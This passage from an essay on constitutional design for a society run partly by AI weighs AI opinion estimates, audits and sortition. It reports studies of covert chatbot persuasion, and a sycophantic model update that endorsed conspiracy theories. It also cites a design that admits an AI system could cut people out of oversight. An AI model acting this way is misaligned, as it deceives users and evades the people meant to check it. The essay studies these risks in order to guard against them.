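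Lazar and Manuali draw a stricter line. They want language models kept out of formal decisions, whether the models summarise what people say, add up their opinions or predict how they would vote. They stress that societies have to make decisions despite deep moral disagreement and large inequalities of power. A defeated minority will often go on believing that the majority is wrong, so its members need some other reason to comply. A fair vote gives them one, because they had an equal part in a procedure they could understand, but a model's verdict does not, however well the model summarised their views. This argument is convincing against letting a model decide, but weaker against letting a councillor read a prediction before casting her own vote, because the losers can still hold her responsible.

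Revel and Pénigaud reach a similar conclusion by asking why a sufficiently sophisticated AI process shouldn't replace voting. They would welcome a tool that invites people to write freely about an issue, prompts them to reflect, and summarises where they agree and disagree, but they call binding use of such summaries "profoundly disempowering". They argue that informed consent to a decision rule requires that everyone can see how the rule works and can see that everyone else can too. Most people can follow a count of ballots, but no one can fully trace how a language model turned 10,000 essays into one paragraph. A model also can't take responsibility for its output the way an elected official or a judge can. And if people came to regard an AI system as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to contradict it.

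The first of these arguments applies to some methods more than others. A random survey with published weights is nearly as easy to explain as an election, so opacity is a reason to avoid binding summaries by language models but not binding polls. Making a named minister answer for the system partly meets the second argument, though she may know little about why it produced a given result. The third would apply even to a transparent system if its reputation were good enough.

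Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that there is a single collective will to estimate. Even a perfect record of preferences can support two results, as when one rule for combining Ana, Ben and Chloe's gains favoured the full lane and another favoured the rush-hour lane. A government that claims to know exactly what the people want therefore hides its own choice of rule, and can accuse its opponents of defying a will they supposedly share. The shopkeeper's standing to keep campaigning against the lane depends on everyone admitting that the official figure could be wrong or could soon change.

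None of this rules out accurate, non-binding forecasts. In *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling*, Cerina and Rouméas (2025) consider objections, including ones about privacy and voters' autonomy, and conclude that the predictive power of AI election polls could be good for electoral democracy.

But advice is easy to ignore. In *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth (2025) draws on her experience running large public consultations at the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. She finds that such input helps reconcile different values but does little to constrain power, because the people who give it often have no leverage. A purely advisory estimate avoids Revel and Pénigaud's objections, but it gives the losers no protection beyond what elections and courts already provide.

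### What people say they would accept

Many people tell pollsters that they have more faith in AI than in politicians. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes seven rounds of online questions and discussion in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Thirty-seven per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* (Slachmuijlder, 2025) reports a round with 1,052 participants in which 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. The share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could therefore be anything from 30 to 58 per cent, so these figures do not clearly support the project's announcement that 58 per cent of people trust chatbots more than elected representatives.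 Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that trust in chatbots averaged 50 per cent across three rounds.

Online panels also miss people who are rarely online, who may well trust chatbots less. More fundamentally, neither question is about whether AI should have power. Someone can believe that her neighbour would make a better mayor than the current one without believing that the neighbour has the right to give orders. Only about 34 per cent of participants trusted AI companies, which would presumably build and maintain any AI system used to govern. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found relatively high trust in AI companies and low confidence in government in Asia, and the reverse in Europe. Respondents in Africa and the Middle East combined moderate trust in AI with a strong desire for human oversight.

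When researchers do ask about power, people are more cautious. *Democracy by algorithm* surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament. In both countries, support was higher for AI that helps members make better decisions than for AI that decides in their place, and opposition to the latter was especially strong in the UK. People who trusted the government were more willing to accept AI, which is some evidence against the idea that people want AI because they have given up on politicians.

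Unlike polls, experiments with random assignment can show whether a difference in procedure causes a difference in attitudes. In an older online experiment, 572 people judged decisions in the European Union made by politicians, by AI systems, or by both together. They considered the existing arrangement, with politicians in charge, the most democratic. A more recent experiment covered the use of AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. Reading about efficiency gains raised people's trust but lowered their sense of control. When the descriptions emphasised risks, such as decisions that citizens can't challenge, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply.

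People seem wary of AI even when it only helps to run a discussion. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in organising a deliberation, such as recruiting a balanced group, checking facts and summarising arguments. Each person saw six of twelve tasks, three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. After each description, they said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the process on five qualities, including fairness, trust and openness to diverse views. Assigning a task to AI significantly reduced both their interest and their ratings. The reductions were smaller among people who saw benefits in AI or thought of it in human terms, and larger among those who worried about its risks.

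If people acted on these answers, an AI-run deliberation would attract too many AI enthusiasts, and balancing the group by age and education would not correct this. But the participants were reacting to short descriptions of a process they had not tried. In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the Americans who used agents rated the agents' discussion about as fair as one they had joined themselves. The two studies differ in country, task and method, so they don't prove that experience removes the penalty. A town could test this by asking the same people before and after a trial.

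Attitudes to democracy can also change for reasons unrelated to whether a procedure is fair. Two experiments, with about 1,200 people each in the UK and the United States, found that seeing AI as a replacement for workers reduced people's satisfaction with democracy. Fear of unemployment is a good reason to want different policies but isn't evidence that last year's election was unfair, and researchers who survey people about legitimacy could easily confuse the two.

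### When the decision goes against people

Most of these studies concern procedures in general, but *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) examined people who had just lost a vote. Its 181 American participants, recruited through an online research platform, voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic workers over foreign ones. Every participant then learned that all three decisions had gone against them.

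The researchers randomly varied two parts of the process. About half of the participants had given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and their views on work. Separately, about half saw a chart of the people interviewed, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted each would support the proposal. They could click on a person to read a short biography and hear parts of their interview, and had to explore three people with different views before seeing the result.

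Among people who had not been through the interview, the chart had these effects, measured in standard deviations:

| Attitude | Effect of seeing the chart |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | +0.77 |
| Trust in the outcome | +0.71 |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 |
| Support for the policies | +0.10 |

An effect of 0.71 means a typical person who saw the chart trusted the outcome more than about 76 per cent of those who didn't. The effect on willingness to comply, which would matter most to a government, is less certain (p = 0.06), and the last figure is indistinguishable from zero. People came to trust decisions they still thought were wrong, which is what losers' consent requires.

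The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it also weakened the effect of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. The researchers suggest that these participants felt more invested and so took defeat harder. The estimate is rough because each of the four groups had only 42 to 48 people. If it is right, a town that interviews its residents at length and then decides against them may disappoint them more than it would have without the interviews.

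In follow-up conversations with 22 participants, many said they wanted to know who had voted which way and why a proposal had failed. One complained that "because the majority of people supported this" was not a reason. Another said she would respect a decision she disliked but could still protest and write letters. These samples are small and self-selected, but they suggest that some people who lose a vote want reasons and a way to continue the argument, as well as a fair count.

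The decisions were shams. The researchers set each result to go against the participant viewing it, and chose which people to display so that their average matched it. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw one that mostly backed it. One participant who saw results without the chart correctly suspected that the vote was rigged. Another, who saw the chart, wondered whether the percentages were real, but stopped doubting after recognizing their own recording. Although the recordings were genuine, they were not a fair sample.

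This was a sensible way to give everyone a similar disappointment, but it also shows how far acceptance can differ from legitimacy, because the chart increased trust in results that no majority had produced. An AI administration with thousands of real interviews could use the same technique to reconcile people to a decision it had already made. A further experiment could give all the losers access to the full count, but show some of them a fair sample of the voters and others a slanted one. If trust fell only among those shown the slanted sample, the chart would be helping people judge whether a result deserved their consent. If trust rose equally in both groups, the chart would be winning their consent whether or not the result deserved it.

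## Finding and reversing mistakes

People can accept a decision that turns out to be wrong, so a constitution also needs ways to find mistakes and undo them. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this was the most important thing about a constitution. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987), he divided states into those where people can remove a government without bloodshed and those where they can't. Philosophers since Plato had asked who should rule. Popper thought the answer mattered little if people could remove their rulers, because a government that can lose office has a strong reason to keep people content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted institutions that would stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, and he didn't believe that the majority is always right.

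In a post-AI state, voters could dismiss every minister and change very little, because the new ministers would inherit the same AI systems with the same instructions and might have no staff who could alter them. Popper's test should therefore apply to the systems too, so that voters can get rid of a benefits system, or its supplier, without a coup or a collapse. Voters also need to know whom to blame. Popper disliked coalition governments partly because no party is fully responsible for what the government does. A ministry that runs on three companies' models has the same problem unless the law makes one named official responsible for each system.

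### Mistakes about facts, wishes and values

Suppose a town builds a bus lane because its AI administration calculated that drivers would lose only two minutes. If they lose twelve, the administration got a fact wrong, and anyone can show this by timing the trip. A referendum probably wouldn't have caught the error, since voters would have relied on the same figure. A citizens' assembly might have caught it, if a member had pressed the engineers on how the figure was calculated.

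The administration may instead have misread what residents want, for example by estimating 55 per cent support when the true figure is 45. Traffic data cannot reveal this error, so someone has to ask the residents, through a vote or a survey of a random sample. Even a careful deliberation can mislead a government about the wider public, as in 2024, when Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments that grew out of a citizens' assembly.

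Values that people later reject are much harder to detect. Suppose the housing-benefit system pays unmarried couples less than married ones, its figures are correct, and 70 per cent of the public approve. Thirty years later most people may be ashamed of the rule. An accurate survey or an honest vote at the time would only have confirmed the rule. An assembly that heard from an unmarried couple might or might not have changed its mind early.

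Extrapolation is supposed to find such mistakes in advance. Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of society, because it depends on what people will know, and anyone who could predict future knowledge would already have it. His argument doesn't rule out rough forecasts, such as that a steady trend in opinion will continue for a few years, but it is stronger against predicting a change of values that depends on an argument nobody has made yet. The best protection against these mistakes is probably to let people argue that a popular rule is wrong, and to keep the rule repealable in case they persuade the rest.

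### Why binding estimates invite misreporting

Once an estimate binds the government, people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five residents want the bus lane to run for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours a day, and the town adopts the average, which is 6. If the resident who wants 10 hours asks for 24, the average rises to 8.8. The median, the middle answer, stays at 6 whatever she says above that. But medians on related questions can contradict one another, as when three residents say how many thousands of pounds the town should spend:

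| Resident | On buses | On parking | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The town can't spend 1 on buses, 1 on parking and 6 in total. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves more generally that, outside simple cases, no rule can both avoid contradictions and remove every incentive to misreport if it accepts every consistent set of answers and treats people and questions even-handedly.

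Larger samples may make people less honest. Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, modelled a policymaker who sets policy by polling people with different information and ideologies. In their model, it can be a stable outcome for everyone to answer truthfully in a small poll, but not in a large one. Roughly, when ten people are polled, each answer moves the policy so much that a resident who exaggerates may push it past what she wants. When a thousand are polled, each answer moves it so little that she can exaggerate without that risk. In a large poll, centrists may still answer truthfully while people at the extremes don't, which makes the usual margin of error wrong.

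American transplant policy already has this weakness. The national transplant network used people's stated priorities to help set the weights that decide who gets a donated lung, and it is developing a similar policy for hearts. In one tentative survey, past organ donation received a weight of 13.9 per cent. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that people could distort such weights by answering strategically, and could also manipulate which factors are weighed.

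### A two-round example of feedback

Even honest answers can mislead if the government's earlier decisions have shaped them. Researchers call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast would change the activity it tried to predict. Some forecasts defeat themselves, as when drivers avoid a road because they expect a jam. Others pull people towards them. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a simple formula for the second case, which for opinion would be

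new support = α × published estimate + (1 − α) × old support

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly opinion follows the estimate. Suppose α is 0.5, and the town is considering bus lanes on two streets. Support for each is 46 per cent, but the model overstates it by 10 points. The town builds a lane wherever the estimate is above 50 per cent. After the first lane opens, the estimating office surveys residents and corrects its model by the gap between the estimate and the survey result.

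| | First street | Second street |
|---|---|---|
| Support before the decision | 46% | 46% |
| Model's estimate | 56% | 56% |
| Correction | none | −5 points |
| Estimate the town acts on | 56% | 51% |
| Support after the decision | 51% | 48.5% |

The survey on the first street finds 51 per cent in favour, so the office concludes that most people wanted the lane and that its model overestimated support by 5 points. After that correction, the estimate for the second street still shows majority support, and the town builds another lane that most residents opposed. If the office had surveyed the first street before announcing its estimate, it would have found the full 10-point error, and the town would not have built the second lane.

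Some of the change in opinion might be healthy, since residents may have discovered that they like the lane. The town could build lanes on randomly chosen streets first and survey residents of the other streets at the same time. That would show how much the decision changed opinion, but not whether residents had learned something or just got used to the lane.

A good forecasting record isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions that shape outcomes can be perfectly calibrated but explain none of the variation in those outcomes. For example, if an office gave every street a 60 per cent chance of backing a lane, and 60 per cent of streets then backed one, its forecasts would be calibrated but wouldn't show which streets were more likely to do so.

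### How far AI can move opinion

Officials whose decisions depend on an estimate of public opinion would be tempted to sway it before measuring it, and AI systems are good at persuasion. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) found that AI systems were better at changing views on British policy than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers or 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. AI also raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for it.

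The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

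These people had agreed to discuss a political subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who first used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others had a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

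Eight weeks of covert argument raised support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation raised it by 21 points. Although the researchers added features to raise economic topics, 40 per cent of the people with the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income, and those who did weren't moved much. People also noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

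This is reassuring about a company or ministry that only slips a political instruction into a popular chatbot. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and retraining the model might have made it more persuasive. A shift of 1 point could also decide a close question, and a survey of 1,000 people would be unlikely to detect it. Auditors would do better to put the same questions to the chatbot regularly and look for changes in its answers.

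The open conversation is more worrying, because a government that interviews residents about a bus lane already has them talking about it. Suppose 46 per cent support the lane, and the interviewer persuades one in ten of the 54 per cent who don't, which is cautious compared with these results. Measured support rises to 51.4 per cent. An interviewer that records opinions at the end of the conversation will measure the effect near its peak, and the town may build a lane on the strength of a majority that disappears within months. A system that asks for opinions should therefore record them before it offers any arguments. A separate body should also survey people who had no interview, and survey both groups again several months later.

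### Sending random decisions to a vote

A town that governs by estimates can check them by putting some of its decisions to a full vote of its residents, with no AI proxies. Suppose the administration settles 400 questions a year, and on 20 of them a vote would have gone the other way. If each decision has the same independent chance s of going to a vote, the chance of catching at least one of k wrong decisions is

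1 − (1 − s)^k

| Wrong decisions | Chance of finding at least one if 5% go to a vote | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |
| 50 | 92% | 99.5% |

Auditing 5 per cent of decisions means about 20 votes a year and, if 20 decisions are wrong, a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Auditing 10 per cent means about 40 votes and an 88 per cent chance. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses the same formula for random audits. Like the random inspections described earlier, these audits can easily miss a few errors. If the town audits 5 per cent and finds no mistakes, it can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 59 decisions were wrong.

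The town must choose which decisions to audit only after the office has published its estimates. If the office knew in advance which questions would go to a vote, it could interview 10,000 people about each of those and rely on a cheap model for the rest. The audit would then overstate the accuracy of the other estimates. Election officials follow the same order when they check machine counts against paper ballots. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Post-Election Tabulation Audits* (2024) describes officials who announce the preliminary result and then have members of the public roll ten-sided dice to select the ballots. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) explains that anyone trying to hide manipulation must not be able to predict which ballots the auditors will inspect.

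If the office publishes its estimates first, residents may drift towards them before they vote. The office could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its complete list, which would fix the estimates without revealing them. The dice would then pick the questions, residents would vote, and the office would reveal the list. Karamuk and colleagues designed a similar system for private data, in which a public network generates the random number seconds after the data holder registers its fingerprints. Their system also guards against repeated draws. If the office could secretly draw 10 per cent of the questions five times and keep the draw that suited it best, its chance of hiding all 20 mistakes would rise from 12 to 48 per cent.

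A draw can't select a decision that the office left off its list, so somebody outside the office has to check that the list is complete. The votes should also happen before the decisions take effect, for the reason the two streets illustrate. If a vote overturns a decision, the town should look further, as officials do in the stricter kind of election audit, where they keep inspecting ballots until the evidence supports the announced winner or they have counted every ballot by hand. Each overturned decision could trigger another draw, and several could suspend the office's power to bind the council.

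A post on the Alignment Forum, *human in the counterfactual loop*, proposes a similar design for AI systems in general. The system consults a person about a very small, random share of its decisions, but it always acts on its prediction of what the person would eventually say if asked. The post suggests that a whole democracy could take the person's place, because the answer can arrive long after the decision. The rare consultations give the system real answers to predict, but the post concedes that a system with a motive to cut people out would have many opportunities to do so.

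### Reports, recall and expiry

When a benefits system loses payments, the tenants who didn't get their money will know, but an audit by vote won't reveal the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI withdrew the change about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the complaints worked because the fault was widespread and easy to joke about. A dull fault that affects only a few people may never attract attention.

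"Constitutional Checks and Balances for a Post-AI Society" proposes a permanent reporting system, modelled partly on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. People report their own experiences, an administrator looks for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action. Suppose ten tenants a month normally report a missing payment, and one month 25 do. If nothing had changed and the reports were independent, the chance of at least that many would be about 1 in 20,000, so the law could require an investigation. The administrator should be independent of the ministry. The system will still miss people who don't know they have lost anything, such as a tenant who was entitled to more than she received.

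OpenAI could reverse its change quickly because it still had the earlier version. In some places voters can recall an elected official, removing her before her term ends. A constitution could extend recall to AI systems, so that enough signatures would force a vote on returning to the previous version or changing the supplier. To give voters a real choice, the state would have to keep the previous version working and retain people who know how to run it.

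An expiry clause ends a law or power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This helps when nobody has noticed a mistake, because supporters of the power have to make the case for it again. But renewal can become routine. Parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire in 2005, yet Congress repeatedly extended them and some lasted until 2020. If all 400 decisions the town makes each year expired after five years, it would eventually face 400 renewals a year on top of its new business. A small group could also end a benefit by delaying the renewal vote. Expiry therefore suits the administration's powers better than payments that people depend on.

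### Interim arrangements

A whole constitution can have an end date. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, describes as work in progress, considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. It favours a coalition of democracies under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. The precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim rules in 1964. The reason given is that designing a world government is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

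The note also proposes giving each country a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. Forethought concedes that fixed shares could become very unfair as real populations change, which is a good reason to set an end date.

The commitment to renegotiate would be hard to enforce. According to the note itself, the project might be able to disarm every other military power, and then nobody could make it renegotiate. Even if governments mean to keep their word, much depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the interim rules continue, every country that benefits from them has a reason to stall. If all authority lapses, the threat of chaos gives the most reckless negotiator an advantage. A better default might be a reduced version of the arrangement that could keep essential services running but not expand its powers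 or build more capable AI.

### Lock-in

Some decisions can't be undone. Suppose the bus lane requires felling an avenue of old trees. The town sees a 60 per cent chance that the result will be worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance that it will be worth −100, so felling them now has an expected value of 20. A trial with temporary barriers would take money and time worth 10 and show which outcome to expect. The town would then fell the trees only if the trial pointed to the good outcome, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example if a town puts off building a flood wall, so delay isn't always the cautious choice.

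Other decisions become irreversible gradually. A ministry may be legally free to return to human clerks, but ten years after it dismissed the last of them, nobody may be able to do the work. Popper recommended reforming one institution at a time, partly because people can then tell which change caused which effect. In a post-AI state, that approach would also keep some offices running the old way while the first changes were tested.

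AI that enforces every rule perfectly could preserve mistakes about values. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, but some couples lived together anyway, and people who knew them could see that they harmed nobody. If the police had detected every offence, fewer people would have seen this, and surveys might have gone on showing support for the law. President Ulysses Grant argued in 1869 that strict enforcement is the best way to get a bad law repealed, and he may have been right about laws that inconvenience most voters, such as an absurdly low speed limit. But a law that hurts only a small minority can be strictly enforced for a long time without losing majority support. A legislature could suspend such a law in a few randomly chosen regions to see what happens.

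Making everything easy to undo would also be a mistake. Suppose 51 per cent of residents support the bus lane, and the town opens or closes it each month according to a new random survey of 1,000 people. About a quarter of these surveys would show the wrong majority, so the lane would open or close four or five times a year. If the town closed the lane only when at least 55 per cent opposed it, sampling error would almost never close it, but a lane that a narrow majority opposed could stay for longer. People also make plans around rules. A shopkeeper won't pay for a loading bay that may be illegal by spring, and a worker can't save sensibly for retirement if the pension age changes every month.

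Popper thought constitutions should not be changed lightly. If every rule were equally easy to repeal, a temporary majority could abolish the next election and with it the means of removing the government. The rights people need to challenge everything else should therefore be harder to repeal than ordinary laws, but still possible to amend. A change might require two votes with an election in between.

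## Ways of combining the parts

Requiring an election between two votes on the same change combines two procedures, so that a mistake made in one can be caught in the other. A constitution could also combine votes with opinion estimates, deliberative assemblies and predictions of people's preferences. *Work in Progress* (Demos, 2026), by Geoff Mulgan and Alex Fischer, treats democracy as a system of connected functions, including elections, scrutiny and public services. For lawmaking, the important functions are proposing a measure, deciding on it, blocking it and reversing it later.

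| Design | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can block | Who can reverse | Legitimacy | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates advise an elected legislature | Members, ministers | The legislature | Courts | The legislature | Voters can dismiss the deciders, but members can ignore the public | Estimates expose unpopular laws, but nothing forces a repeal |
| Estimates decide unless someone calls a vote | The AI administration | The estimate, or voters if there is a vote | Citizens, by petition | Voters | Anyone can start a petition, but silence counts as consent | Quick to adjust, but unnoticed errors stand |
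| An assembly drafts and a referendum ratifies | The assembly | Voters | Parliament, voters | Voters | Everyone has an equal final say, but only yes or no | Voters can stop a bad draft, but repeal is slow |
| An elected chamber shares power with one chosen by lot | Either chamber | Both chambers | Either chamber | Both chambers | One chamber answers to voters and the other resembles them, but nobody can dismiss the second | The chambers have different blind spots, but either can prevent a repeal |
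| A CEV-like adviser works under a human veto | The adviser, among others | Legislature or voters | Legislature or voters | Legislature or voters | People have the last word, but may defer to the machine | It may spot bad values early, but nobody can check its predictions |

Advisory estimates would require the smallest change, since governments already read polls, but would give the public no power beyond its vote in elections.

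Only a system in which estimates decide by default could settle hundreds of questions a year. *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay about designing a government from scratch, sketches a similar scheme in which AI systems write laws based on conversations with citizens. Human representatives could still sign bills and veto bad ones, and citizens could choose to vote directly on issues that mattered to them. But many people would probably never do so, just as few of Habermolt's users revised what their agents had written.

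A constitution with two chambers could require both to agree before the AI administration gains a power, but let either one suspend that power. A CEV-like adviser can only make proposals and give warnings, so how well that design works depends on the people who hold the veto.

### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

Ireland is the best-known example of combining an assembly with a referendum. Both houses of its parliament must pass any change to the constitution, and then voters must approve it. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and an independent chair recommended same-sex marriage, according to IrishCentral. Parliament passed the amendment in March 2015 and voters approved it in May. The change to the abortion law in 2018 followed the same sequence, as did two amendments that voters rejected in 2024.

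| Year | Proposal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| 2018 | Remove the constitutional ban on abortion | 66% | 34% |
| 2024 | Recognise families not founded on marriage | 32.3% | 67.7% |
| 2024 | Replace a clause on mothers' duties in the home with one on family care | 26.1% | 73.9% |

The 2015 vote shares come from the official count in referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015*. The Irish Times reported that every constituency except Donegal voted to lift the abortion ban in 2018. A list by Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ (2024), shows that the care amendment was defeated more heavily than any other proposed amendment since 1937.

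Voters don't always follow an assembly's advice. On the day Irish voters approved same-sex marriage, 73.1 per cent of them rejected another of the convention's proposals, which would have let people run for president at 21.

In 2024 the text put to voters also differed from what the assembly had wanted. According to JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024), the assembly had called for stronger language obliging the government to protect women's rights, and a parliamentary committee had suggested a broader definition of the family. The government instead proposed to recognise families founded on "other durable relationships", and to have the state "strive" to support care within families. According to International IDEA's *Irish voters reject constitutional changes* (2024), every party in parliament except the socially conservative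 Aontú supported the changes.

Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, later reported that 38 per cent of No voters on the family amendment objected mainly to the poorly defined phrase "durable relationships". Parliament had passed the text only 44 days before the vote. The commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) recommends publishing a proposed amendment at least 16 weeks before a referendum.

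Nobody knows whether the assembly's own wording would have won. According to eolas Magazine, Mary Lou McDonald, the leader of the opposition party Sinn Féin, said that as prime minister she would hold the votes again with that wording. A cheaper safeguard would be to send any altered text back to the assembly and print its opinion in the official booklet. If the assembly objected, voters could choose between the two versions and no change. With three options, the law would also need a rule for cycles like Ana, Ben and Chloe's.

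### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregon uses a mini-public to inform voters but gives it no power to change the text of a ballot measure. In the state's Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 randomly selected citizens spend three to five days on one measure, hearing expert witnesses and weighing rival claims. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, the citizens then write a Citizens' Statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

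The first reviews covered Measure 73, on longer minimum sentences for some repeat offenders, and Measure 74, on licensed suppliers of medical cannabis. The *Evaluation of the 2010 Citizens' Initiative Review* (2021) found that voters who read the statements learned more about both measures and became much less inclined to support either. People who choose to read the statements may differ from those who don't, but in an online experiment, reading the statement on Measure 73 also changed how people intended to vote.

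The panel had opposed Measure 73 by 21 votes to 3 but supported Measure 74 by 13 to 11. Readers therefore turned against Measure 74 even though the panel narrowly favoured it. They may have weighed the arguments for themselves or taken the close vote as a warning.

Measure 73 passed anyway, with about 57 per cent of the vote. Most voters in 2010 didn't know about the review and didn't read its statements. If a quarter of voters read a statement and it lowers their support by 20 points, overall support falls by only 5 points. This kind of review preserves everyone's equal vote, but it can correct a mistake only if enough people read its statements.

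### Lawmaking by several bodies chosen by lot

Some reformers would let people chosen by lot write the laws and pass them too. Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, argues that no single body of this kind can do the whole job. Volunteers are committed but unrepresentative. Long terms build expertise but let fewer people take part, and discussion helps a group solve problems but can also lead it into groupthink. He would therefore divide the work:

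1. An Agenda Council, drawn by lot from volunteers, chooses the subjects that need new laws. Anyone can also start a petition to force a subject onto the agenda.
2. Interest Panels of about a dozen volunteers draft bills. Experts, cranks and lobbyists can all join, because the panels can't pass anything.
3. A Review Panel of perhaps 150 people, also drawn by lot from volunteers, holds hearings and combines the drafts into a final bill. Members serve for about three years and can't choose their policy area.
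4. A Policy Jury of at least 400 people hears the case for and against that one bill, then votes by secret ballot without discussing it. Service is compulsory except in cases of hardship, and lasts a week at most.

A Rules Council sets the procedures, and its members can't know which future bills those procedures will help. An Oversight Council hears complaints about biased presentations and can dismiss the staff responsible. Members of both councils are chosen by lot.

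Bouricius takes the idea of dividing the work from ancient Athens. From 402 BC the Athenian assembly could no longer pass laws itself and could only ask for a panel of citizens chosen by lot, typically 1,001 of them, to consider a proposal. The panel gave each proposal a second hearing, away from the orators who might have stirred up the assembly.

The main objection is that nobody can vote a jury out. Bouricius replies that court jurors don't answer to voters either, because their job is to judge, not to represent a constituency. A secret ballot also makes bribery risky, since the buyer can't tell how a juror voted. This is a good answer to worries about corruption, but a jury still fails Popper's test of whether people can remove their rulers. One of Bouricius's options does better because it replaces only one of a legislature's two elected chambers, so voters can still dismiss the members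 of the other.

Many people would get to serve. If a country with 50 million adults passed 500 laws a year, each with its own jury of 400, it would need 200,000 jurors annually. Over sixty years almost a quarter of adults could take part, compared with about one in 550 for the ten yearly assemblies considered earlier.

Close verdicts would still depend partly on luck. If 52 per cent of the public would support a bill after hearing the same presentations, a random jury of 400 would reject it about one time in five, so a narrow result should go to a second jury or a referendum. AI systems would probably prepare the presentations, so the Oversight Council would need the power to change AI suppliers and independent technical help to decide when to do so.

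### Futarchy

Bouricius's jurors have to judge both what a law would do and whether that result is worth having. Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, would separate the two tasks. Under his proposal, futarchy, elected representatives set the goals and betting markets choose the policies:

1. Representatives define a measure of national welfare. They might start with national income and add lifespan, leisure or the state of the environment.
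2. Someone proposes a policy and pays a fee, which the state returns many times over if the policy passes.
3. Traders buy and sell an asset that will later pay out in proportion to measured welfare. In one market the trades count only if the policy becomes law, and in another only if it doesn't. All other trades are void.
4. If the price in the first market stays clearly higher, for example for two weeks, the policy becomes law. A further market can veto it by predicting harm to welfare as representatives will define it a year later.
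5. Independent agencies measure welfare, and the traders collect their winnings.

Suppose a town scores its welfare from 0 to 100 and the asset pays £1 per point. A trader who expects a score of 64 with the bus lane can buy at £61 in the market that assumes the lane. If the town builds it and she is right, she gains £3. If the town doesn't build it, she gets her money back.

People who know something useful therefore have a reason to trade on it, and uninformed traders tend to lose money. Hanson cites a study in which betting markets were closer than opinion polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. But bets on an election are settled within months, while the effects of a pension law may take decades to appear.

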